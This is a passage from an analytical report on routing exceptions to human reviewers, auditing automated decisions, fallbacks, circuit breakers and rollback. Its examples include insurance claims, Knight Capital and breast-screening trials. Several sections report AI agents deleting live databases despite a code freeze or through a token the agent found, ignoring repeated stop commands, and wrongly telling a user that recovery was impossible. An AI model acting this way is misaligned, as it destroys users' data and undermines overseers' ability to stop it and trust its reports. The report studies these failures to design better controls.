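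Later outcomes take less work to collect because they happen anyway, but they can be a poor substitute for a proper check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. The researchers watched the other 74 for later signs of a clot, which could miss a small clot that dissolved by itself.

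Different outcome measures can also give different results. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Chats that the AI handled without any escalation received ratings 0.858 points lower than chats handled entirely by people, but the rate of repeat contacts was about the same. A manager who looked only at repeat contacts would have missed the lower ratings. Neither measure shows whether the AI gave the right answer.

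Alarms for changed inputs compare recent cases with earlier ones. If claims on a new type of policy grow from 4% to 40% of the total, an alarm can go off before anyone has reviewed any of those claims. But this kind of alarm would have been little use against Michigan's MiDAS, whose rules were wrong from the first day. It would also miss a garage that starts inflating its bills if its paperwork otherwise looks the same.

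Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a general version of this limit. Two worlds can have the same inputs, scores and past results, even though all of today's automatic decisions are right in one and wrong in the other. No alarm based on that information can distinguish the two worlds. Somebody has to check recent decisions or assume that the error rate hasn't changed much since the last check.

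### What a falling escalation rate means

Managers may prefer to watch the escalation rate because they can calculate it without an audit. In the notation from the claims office, it equals

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is the share of claims that are exceptions, *m* the share of exceptions missed and *f* the share of routine claims falsely escalated. The rate can therefore fall for good or bad reasons. Suppose it drops from 6.5% to 5.75%, so that reviewers receive 575 claims a day instead of 650.

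| What changed | Exceptions escalated | False escalations | Exceptions missed | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 160 | 490 | 40 | 58 |
| The router makes fewer false escalations | 160 | 415 | 40 | 57 |
| Half as many exceptions arrive | 80 | 495 | 20 | 39 |
| The router misses more exceptions | 85 | 490 | 115 | 124 |

The last two rows look almost identical to the reviewers, who find 80 exceptions among 575 claims in one and 85 in the other. But the office makes about three times as many wrong decisions in the last row as in the row above it. A random audit of 617 automatic claims would probably reveal the difference, since it would find about seven errors on average in the last row and two in the row above.

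A low rate can also mean that a check isn't running. According to early documentation for the shipping-document system in *Trace2Policy* (2026), a language model examined fewer than 1% of cases. The real figure was 0%, because an earlier rule passed every case that would have reached the model. In a test of another version, every call to the model failed and the system treated the failures as approvals.

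*Act or Escalate?* found that escalation behaviour varies substantially between language models, so changing the AI can alter the escalation rate even if the cases stay the same. The rate could also stay the same while a whole kind of exception disappears from the queue, because a replacement model may send different cases to people than the old one did. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) deals with this problem.

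### When the escalation rate becomes a target

A target for fewer escalations encourages staff to lower the threshold, because that is the easiest way to meet the target. The threshold then moves in the wrong direction when exceptions become more common. If a storm doubles the claims office's exceptions to 400 a day, the escalation rate should rise to 8%, or 800 claims a day. To keep the rate at 6.5%, the office would have to leave 150 of those claims to the AI.

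Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose moving the threshold according to the errors that people find. Reviewers check every case below the threshold and a random share *γ* of those above it. The organisation chooses *α*, the share of the AI's errors that it is willing to leave unreviewed. (In the claims office, that share is currently about 24%.) With *η* as the step size, the threshold changes after each error:

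- An error found by a random check raises it by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*.
- An error found below the threshold lowers it by *ηα*.

If *γ* is 5% and *α* is 10%, an error found in a random check raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error found in the review queue lowers it. This is partly because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors.

The method works even if the AI's confidence scores are poor, although better scores mean fewer reviews. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors left unreviewed differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of errors the AI has made so far, including those that reviewers corrected. With *γ* at 5% and *η* at 0.01, the claims office would need about 2,400 AI errors, or 13 days, to guarantee a difference of at most five percentage points. It would also need about 470 extra reviews a day at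 its present threshold. Lowering *γ* to 1% would reduce the extra reviews to about 94 a day, but the same guarantee would take about 21 days.

### Auditors make mistakes and cost money

Gibbs and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, but real auditors make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose the office's auditors recognise 90% of wrong decisions but also call 1% of correct decisions wrong. They would report an error rate of 1.43%, about three times the true rate, and most of the errors they reported would be false alarms.

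If the office knows how often its auditors make each mistake, it can correct the result:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (1.43% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.48%. But if the office wrongly believed the false alarm rate was 0.5%, it would calculate an error rate of about 1.04%, more than double the true rate. When the auditors' reliability is unknown, one judgment per case is generally not enough to work out the true rate, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). The paper suggests collecting repeated judgments or having an expert settle disagreements.

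Auditors would call about nine of the 617 audited claims wrong, and a second person could recheck those in an afternoon. Finding the errors that auditors overlook is harder, because somebody has to recheck a sample of the claims they cleared. An auditor who reads only the claim file will also miss an inflated bill for the same reason the AI did, so some audits need a phone call to the customer or another garage.

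An AI auditor would save money but would itself need checking. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the first checker's decisions, the two agreed on only 74.2%.

Random audits are a poor investment if they only correct individual mistakes. At $25 a review, checking 617 claims costs about $15,400, and correcting the three errors it finds saves $1,500 if a wrong decision costs $500. The audit is worthwhile if one of those errors leads the office to a fault that affects many other claims. The office's automatic errors cost about $22,700 a day, so a fix that removed most of them would pay for the audit in about a day.

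More auditing can reduce the total human work. Deng simulated a fraud system that may decide cases automatically only where enough recent audits show that its error rate is acceptable. When 5% of cases were audited, people reviewed 27.0% of all cases, including those the system wasn't yet allowed to decide. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the system was allowed to decide more cases. At 20% and 30%, the extra audits added more work than they saved, and the total rose to 29.5% and 37.6%.

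## What should the system do when nobody can decide, or when it decided wrongly?

Audits can show the claims office that its router misses exceptions, but the office also has to prepare, in advance, a fallback for claims that no reviewer has time to decide and a means of rollback for money it has already paid in error. Rollback means returning software, data or decisions to an earlier state after an error.

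### Four kinds of fallback

If the AI can't settle a claim and no reviewer is free, the office can stop all automatic decisions until somebody has dealt with the problem. It can continue with reduced powers, for example by letting the AI pay only claims under $200. It can defer the difficult claim and carry on with the rest. Or it can apply a conservative default, a preset answer that should do little harm if it is wrong.

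| Fallback | Insurance payment | Driverless taxi | Cancer scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody gets paid | The car may block the road | No patient gets a result |
| Reduced powers | The AI pays small claims only | The car drives slowly to the kerb | The AI reports only clearly normal scans |
| Defer | One customer waits for the money | Rarely possible in moving traffic | A tumour may grow during the wait |
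| Conservative default | Pay now, reclaim any excess later | Treat a dark signal as a four-way stop | Call the patient back for more tests |

None of these is safe in every situation. The office can often make up for a late payment by adding interest, but not if the customer has lost a job because they had no car. A stopped taxi may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. A delayed diagnosis doesn't block anyone or set off an alarm, so the harm can grow for months before anyone notices. Calling every patient back frightens healthy people and takes up appointments that ill people need.

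It also matters whose losses count. Let *v* be the probability that a claim is valid. Approving it by default does less expected harm than refusing it when

(1 − *v*) · cost of a wrong approval < *v* · cost of a wrong refusal

Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be valid, a wrong approval would cost the office $500, and a wrong refusal would cost the customer $200. Approving the claim then has an expected cost of $50, and refusing it has an expected cost of $180. But an office that counted only its own money would put the cost of a wrong refusal at zero and refuse every claim. MiDAS had a default of this kind, because it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

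Garages can exploit a generous default. If they learn that the office pays unreviewed claims whenever the queue is long, they will send their inflated bills on the busiest days, and the 90% figure will no longer be right.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the state a fallback should reach is called a minimal risk condition. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A driverless taxi has to reach this condition without a human driver. Depending on what has failed, it might stop in its lane, pull over or return to a depot.

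Choosing among these requires a correct picture of the scene, which may be what has failed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but here it was far worse.

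Cars that still have a driver also need a time limit for the driver's response. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that alerts its driver to take over normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. At 60 kilometres an hour, it travels about 167 metres in that time, so the software must be able to keep driving safely after the alert.

### How long to wait for a person

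The claims office has days rather than seconds, but it faces the same choice between waiting longer and using the fallback. Let *c* be the cost of each day's delay and *W* the expected further wait. Let *F* be the expected cost of errors under the fallback and *R* the expected cost of a reviewer's errors. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

*c* · *W* < *F* − *R*

Suppose the fallback is wrong 30% of the time, a reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong decision costs $500. A reviewer's decision then saves $140 on average compared with the fallback. If each day without a car costs the customer $30, the office should wait for a reviewer only if it expects an answer within about 4.7 days.

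Only the remaining wait matters, and it can grow while a claim sits in the queue. When claims arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, a claim that has already waited two days may have a longer wait ahead than when it arrived. A fixed time limit is cruder than the formula but easier to enforce, provided the timer doesn't run on the same software as the stalled queue.

The office must also decide what happens if the reviewer answers after the fallback has run. A late answer on an insurance claim can serve as a correction, but a late answer to a car can be dangerous, because "safe to go" may describe a junction as it was 40 seconds earlier. The system should cancel expired requests.

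### Circuit breakers

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows, without waiting for anyone to find out why. In software, a circuit breaker is a control that cuts off a failing component once a measurement crosses a limit. After a pause, it lets a few cases through as a test and restores normal service only if they succeed.

The claims office normally escalates about 65 of every 1,000 claims. If claims are independent and the office checks each batch of 1,000, an upper limit of 100 would cause a false alarm only about once in 25 years. The office would also need a lower limit, because the escalation rate can fall when the router starts missing exceptions. It would need limits on what the AI does too, such as the total it pays to one garage in a day.

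When the breaker trips, the office can't send every claim to people, because its reviewers handle 650 claims a day and would need more than 15 days to clear one day's 10,000. It could instead narrow what the AI may do, for example by capping automatic payments at $2,000 and deferring anything larger. If 5% of claims exceed the cap, this adds as many as 500 claims a day to a queue that is already growing, but it limits the office's loss from each missed exception to $2,000.

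Loosening the threshold would shorten the queue but give the AI more power just when its cases have become unusual. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter and returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

A breaker should also stop software from resubmitting failed requests indefinitely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that unrestricted retries add load just when capacity has fallen, and suggests reserving some capacity for recovery.

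The breaker must work without the AI's cooperation, whatever it measures. Huang reports that when the Meta researcher's email agent began deleting her messages, the researcher sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on until she ended the process by hand. Ending the process worked regardless of how the agent interpreted her commands, which were just more text to it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

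Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 partly because its trading software had no adequate breaker to halt it automatically. Knight also ignored warnings and tried a rollback that made the problem worse. Knight's "router" was a program called SMARS that split customers' orders among stock exchanges and other trading venues, not an exception router. The software wasn't AI, but all three failures could happen in an AI system.

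*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

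A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

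When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending out orders without recording that it had already filled them. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Each customer order was producing about 19,000 trades, so an automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving SMARS would probably have exposed the fault almost at once. The SEC's order lists this comparison among the missing controls.

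Staff tried to find the cause while SMARS kept trading. To fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster. Knight had restored its old software without restoring the old conditions, in which no order carried that flag. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, but Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

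Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013).

### Three kinds of rollback

Knight's staff tried to restore earlier software. The claims office might also need to restore data or correct past decisions, and each requires different preparation.

| What the office restores | What it needs beforehand | What may remain unrepaired |
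|---|---|---|
| Software | Complete, numbered releases, including settings | Every decision already made |
| Data | Snapshots, and practice in restoring them | Payments and letters already sent |
| Past decisions | A record of how each case was handled | Harm that came before the correction |

To restore an earlier version of the software, the office needs the old threshold, written rules, AI model and model instructions as well as the router's old code, because a change to any of them can alter which claims go to people. If the office rents its model from another company, the old version may no longer be available. Even a perfect restoration only prevents new errors and does not correct past ones.

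To restore data, the office needs a snapshot, a copy of the database at a given moment. Restoring one works well when somebody has deleted or scrambled the data, but badly when wrong decisions are scattered among right ones. Going back to a snapshot from 30 days ago would remove the 1,080 wrong decisions on missed exceptions, along with nearly 299,000 others, almost all of them correct.

The office has to find past decisions before it can correct them. It decides about 280,500 claims automatically in 30 days, and its reviewers would need about 430 days to recheck them all. But if the fault affects only the new type of battery, and the office has recorded each claim's type and the version of the router that handled it, the reviewers can recheck only the battery claims that the faulty version left to the AI. If there were 3,000 of these, rechecking them would take under five days.

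The record should also include the router's score, the threshold and the information available at the time. The office can then run the stored claims through a corrected router to see which ones it would escalate, although this can't find exceptions that the corrected router still misses. The office also needs to know which other systems received each decision. If it reclaims an overpayment but doesn't update the fraud check, the garage keeps its undeserved low risk score.

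### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent in July 2025 when the agent deleted his database, which held records on executives and data on more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent also gave him wrong information about rollback.

According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised, so a command run during development could destroy live records.

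When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", while a press report held by the AI Incident Database quotes his post that "the rollback did work". Both accounts could be true if he started the rollback himself.

SaaStr called the agent's answer a lie, but also reported that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so the agent may have presented a guess as fact. The public documentation already said that a rollback reversed database changes, as The Stack (2025) pointed out. Anyone facing a similar loss should check the recovery options independently, because people who wrongly believe recovery is impossible may give up on data that still exists, or overwrite it while rebuilding.

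Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, giving the agent access to the recovery documentation and adding a mode in which users can plan without changing anything. In October 2025 it began keeping deleted databases for seven days, according to Replit (2025).

The separation also changed what a rollback does. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* promises that users "never have to worry about losing" their work. Further down, it explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore the live one through a separate procedure. This is sensible, since undoing a change to an app's code shouldn't erase its customers' latest orders. But a user who expects a rollback to restore everything will be mistaken.

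Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they collected that what people can stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the model. Replit's separation of databases fits this conclusion well, because it protects live data without requiring the agent to get better at following instructions.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Restoring a snapshot can bring back a deleted record, but it can't undo a step like mailing a letter. For steps like this, the office needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of the old one. In 1987, database researchers described a systematic way to do this, called a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ succeed but *T*₄ fails, the software runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, in that order.

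Suppose the office approves a claim, raises the customer's premium and pays the garage, but then can't complete the last step, closing the file, because the claim is a duplicate. It asks for the money back, lowers the premium and withdraws the approval. But the garage might refuse to repay or have gone bankrupt. The office should therefore pay as late in the sequence as it can, after the checks that might reveal a problem.

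*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, describes a system by Chang and Geng that uses sagas for groups of agents. The survey also covers a danger in restoring an agent from a saved copy. If the office returns an agent to its state on Monday, the agent has no record of paying a garage on Tuesday and may pay it again. It may also regain a permission that a manager withdrew that day. One remedy is to keep a record of irreversible effects and use it to decide whether the agent should repeat its earlier steps or take a new path.

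When no compensating action would be good enough, a delay before the step gives people time to cancel it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran on Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both.

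Railway already had a 48-hour delay for people who deleted a volume through its website, but not for the command that the agent used. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that automated scripts had long relied on such commands taking effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway then extended the delay to commands sent by software, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced.

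*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain, the part of the system that a single fault can damage. A backup on the same volume as the original data is inside that domain, and so is a backup on another continent if the agent holds a password that can delete it.

A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with average *μ*, the chance that nobody notices within a delay *D* is

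e^(−*D*/*μ*)

People usually notice the loss of a live database quickly. If they take 12 hours on average, the chance that nobody notices within 48 hours is about 2%. For an archive that somebody opens every ten days on average, that chance is about 82%. Archives therefore need longer deletion delays or an alert whenever software schedules a deletion.

### How well agents recover

Few researchers have measured how well recovery works for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* counts 27 works on rollback among the 435 it surveyed. None of them reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data the system loses, or how much time and computing recovery takes.

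Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, have since measured one part of it. They ran each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with a fault. This let them calculate

conditional recovery = Pr(success with the fault | success without it)

The condition keeps tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway from counting as failures to recover.

In the main experiment, the fault was a lost confirmation. The agent sends a payment, the bank makes it, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent tries again, it pays twice. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, but conditional recovery was 46.7%. When the software just retried after any error, 53% of runs produced a duplicate action.

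Two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did no better. Together they completed 79% of tasks normally and recovered in 21% of cases with simple retries. Sah and colleagues then changed the simulated services instead of the models. Each request carried an identifying key, and every service ignored a second request with the same key. Conditional recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

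The moment of the fault mattered too. On four tasks that allowed a comparison, the commercial models' conditional recovery was as follows.

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check what happened, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action took effect | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After it took effect, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first did little to help with half-finished actions. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent could see what was already in place and continue from there. In the other three tasks, it couldn't see the damage or had no permitted way to repair it.

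The test has only 12 tasks, all in simulated services with one fault at a time, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The recovery methods were mostly fixed procedures around the model, so the results are more useful for designing services than for judging models. The agents in these tests had also chosen the right action, and nobody yet seems to have measured how well an agent can undo an action it should never have taken.

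### Releasing a change in stages

The claims office can limit the damage by introducing its AI gradually, because a few errors are easier to undo than many. If the AI and router handle a random 5% of claims at first and staff decide the rest as before, wrong decisions on missed exceptions fall from 36 a day to about 1.8.

With 21 random checks a day, the office will still take about ten days to find the first wrong automatic decision, because the share of automatic decisions that are wrong hasn't changed. By then it will have made about 18 wrong decisions on missed exceptions instead of 360.

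Other evidence accumulates much more slowly. At 5% of traffic, the AI decides only about 467 claims a day alone. To estimate its error rate to within a fifth, the office would have to check every one of these for about 42 days, whereas at full traffic about two days of claims would be enough. A kind of claim that normally arrives ten times a day would reach the new system once every two days. The office would also learn little about overload, because the router would send people only about 32 claims a day.

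The office should therefore set conditions in advance for each increase in the AI's authority, such as a minimum number of audited claims of each important kind, and keep the old process ready in case it has to return to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. For example, a good record on windscreen repairs would not justify letting the AI decide when to write off a car.

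Knight also installed its code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the stock exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the first orders that could expose the fault apparently arrived when all the servers were in use. If Knight had accepted only 5% of those orders on the first morning, about 11 of the 212 would have reached the faulty code. Those 11 could still have produced about 200,000 unwanted trades in 45 minutes, at about 19,000 trades each, so Knight would have needed an automatic halt as well.

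## Does sending only exceptions to people make the whole system safer?

Whether exception routing makes the whole system safer depends on the alternative. The claims office could instead have reviewers decide every claim or leave every claim to the AI. With the error rates used so far, reviewers would get 200 of the 10,000 daily claims wrong and the AI about 190, compared with 58 under exception routing.

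Routing leads to fewer mistakes than full human review when the AI makes fewer mistakes on the automatic stream than people would. In the office, the AI gets about 45 of those 9,350 claims wrong, and reviewers would get 187 wrong. Routing leads to fewer mistakes than full automation when people make fewer mistakes on the escalated cases than the AI would. Reviewers get 13 of the 650 escalated claims wrong, and the AI would get about 144 wrong.

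The first comparison depends on how well people review. If reviewers got only 0.3% of the automatic claims wrong, they would make 28 mistakes on them instead of the AI's 45, and full human review would be safer. If they approved claims without reading them, routing could be much safer. The result therefore depends on whether "human review" means the review a procedure describes or the review people actually perform.

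### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading without AI or to screening in which Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

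The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. This is the closest screening has to a count of missed exceptions, although some of the tumours weren't visible at the time of the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The workload and detection figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

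| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

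Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the women were apparently no worse off, though it is less certain that they were better off. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference between 82 cancers and 93 could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial narrowly met its target.

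The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355, although two random groups of almost the same size should have had similar numbers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused trouble. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, with the same 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should make the result easier to interpret, because the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round if the AI found them early.

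### Why routing can't take all the credit

In MASAI, the software determined how much human attention each woman got, but at least one radiologist read every examination. Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing health professionals with AI.

The software also helped the radiologists read the examinations. For those with scores of 8 to 10, it marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after a first reading without the marks. They could see the risk scores from the start. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they showed the scores deliberately, because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was rare in a group and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common. The galaxy sorters in the experiment by Pesenti and colleagues had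 no such information about their mix of cases.

Removing the second reader would normally reduce detection. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI removed the second reader for more than nine in ten women and found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, so something else must have more than offset the loss.

The marks and scores are the most obvious possible explanation. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study that added AI support to double reading, with no reduction in workload. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. The study compared women with a matched group from earlier years rather than assigning them at random, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI, but it suggests that AI support can raise detection without routing.

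To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group, in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. MASAI didn't have one. As the next best option, its researchers are running the same software on the control group's examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. They can then compare how radiologists performed on high-risk and low-risk examinations with and without the AI's help.

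### AITIC: scans that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that tested exception routing in its full sense. The AI strategy classified examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. As in the parallel processing described earlier, all 31,301 women also had a standard double reading without AI, so nobody depended on the AI alone.

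OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the underlying counts.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers that the other strategy missed | 54 | 24 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 5.5% | 4.8% |

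Workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, which meant 30 more cancers were found. Recalls rose by about 15%, or roughly 220 women, exceeding the 5% increase the trial allowed.

Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in the low-risk group, where no radiologist would have looked, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 with the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. The 54 should be compared with all 24 missed cancers, so using the 11 makes Transpara, ScreenPoint's own product, look better.

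The 11 cancers make it possible to estimate what routing did by itself. On the 19,917 low-risk examinations, double reading found 11 cancers and the AI strategy found none. On the remaining 11,384, the AI strategy found 54 that double reading had missed and missed 13 that it had found, a gain of 41. The overall gain of 30 is therefore a gain of 41 where people read with AI support minus a loss of 11 where nobody read. Two radiologists reading everything with AI support might have found about 239 cancers. (They might also have read less well without the concentration of likely cancers that routing gave them.)

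That would have taken nearly 40,000 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer, and many screening programmes are short of radiologists. A clinic that can manage only 22,768 readings could screen 11,384 women with standard double reading and would find about 72 cancers. With single reading, it could screen twice as many women and would find perhaps 133. The AI strategy found 228 with the same number of readings. Dropping human reading of low-risk scans looks like a small loss of safety for a clinic that has enough radiologists, but it could be a large gain for one that has to turn women away.

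### What is still missing from AITIC

The count of 11 includes only cancers that a radiologist spotted. If the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer in the low-risk group, it would become known only if it later appeared as an interval cancer. According to OncoDaily, the trial couldn't assess interval cancers because every woman had both kinds of reading and doctors acted on the findings of both.

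Counting the interval cancers among those 19,917 women would still be useful, because it would show how many cancers occur in women labelled low-risk. It couldn't show which strategy was better, since both had cleared the same women. By January 2026, two years had passed since the last women were screened.

The type of scan also seems to matter. Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. That is about one in 1,000 low-risk tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one in 5,400 low-risk ordinary mammograms. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, who had ordinary mammograms, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,100. The two figures for ordinary mammograms are close, but both are based on only a few cancers. The tomosynthesis figure may be higher partly because radiologists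 can see more on those scans, so there is more for the AI to miss.

AITIC also excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer, according to its CenterWatch registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls from single-read examinations were for symptoms the woman reported, such as a lump. A reported lump can be decisive but may not show in the image, so a clinic that copied AITIC would need another way to send women with symptoms to a person. ScreenPoint says regulators in the US and Europe haven't approved Transpara for use without a human reader.

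Neither trial compared routing with full automation. Other evidence is mixed. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a 2023 Swedish study found AI alone on par with double reading. But radiologists in Derby, England, found that AI recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*.

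### Harm in flagged coding sessions

For coding agents, the closest thing to an outcome study is Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sessions come from real work rather than a laboratory test, the comparison is between auto mode and the review that people actually perform.

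Anthropic took the sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. The grading model scored them from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap between the two modes held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

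The biggest weakness is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag those 63 and 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 63 harmful sessions and 2,562 harmless ones in auto mode, 2.4% are harmful. Auto mode would look safer even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The bias could also run the other way and hide an even larger advantage for auto mode.

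Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more dangerous systems. The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model treated vague instructions as consent, as auto mode's classifier tends to, it would classify some overeager actions as requested and leave them out of the count.

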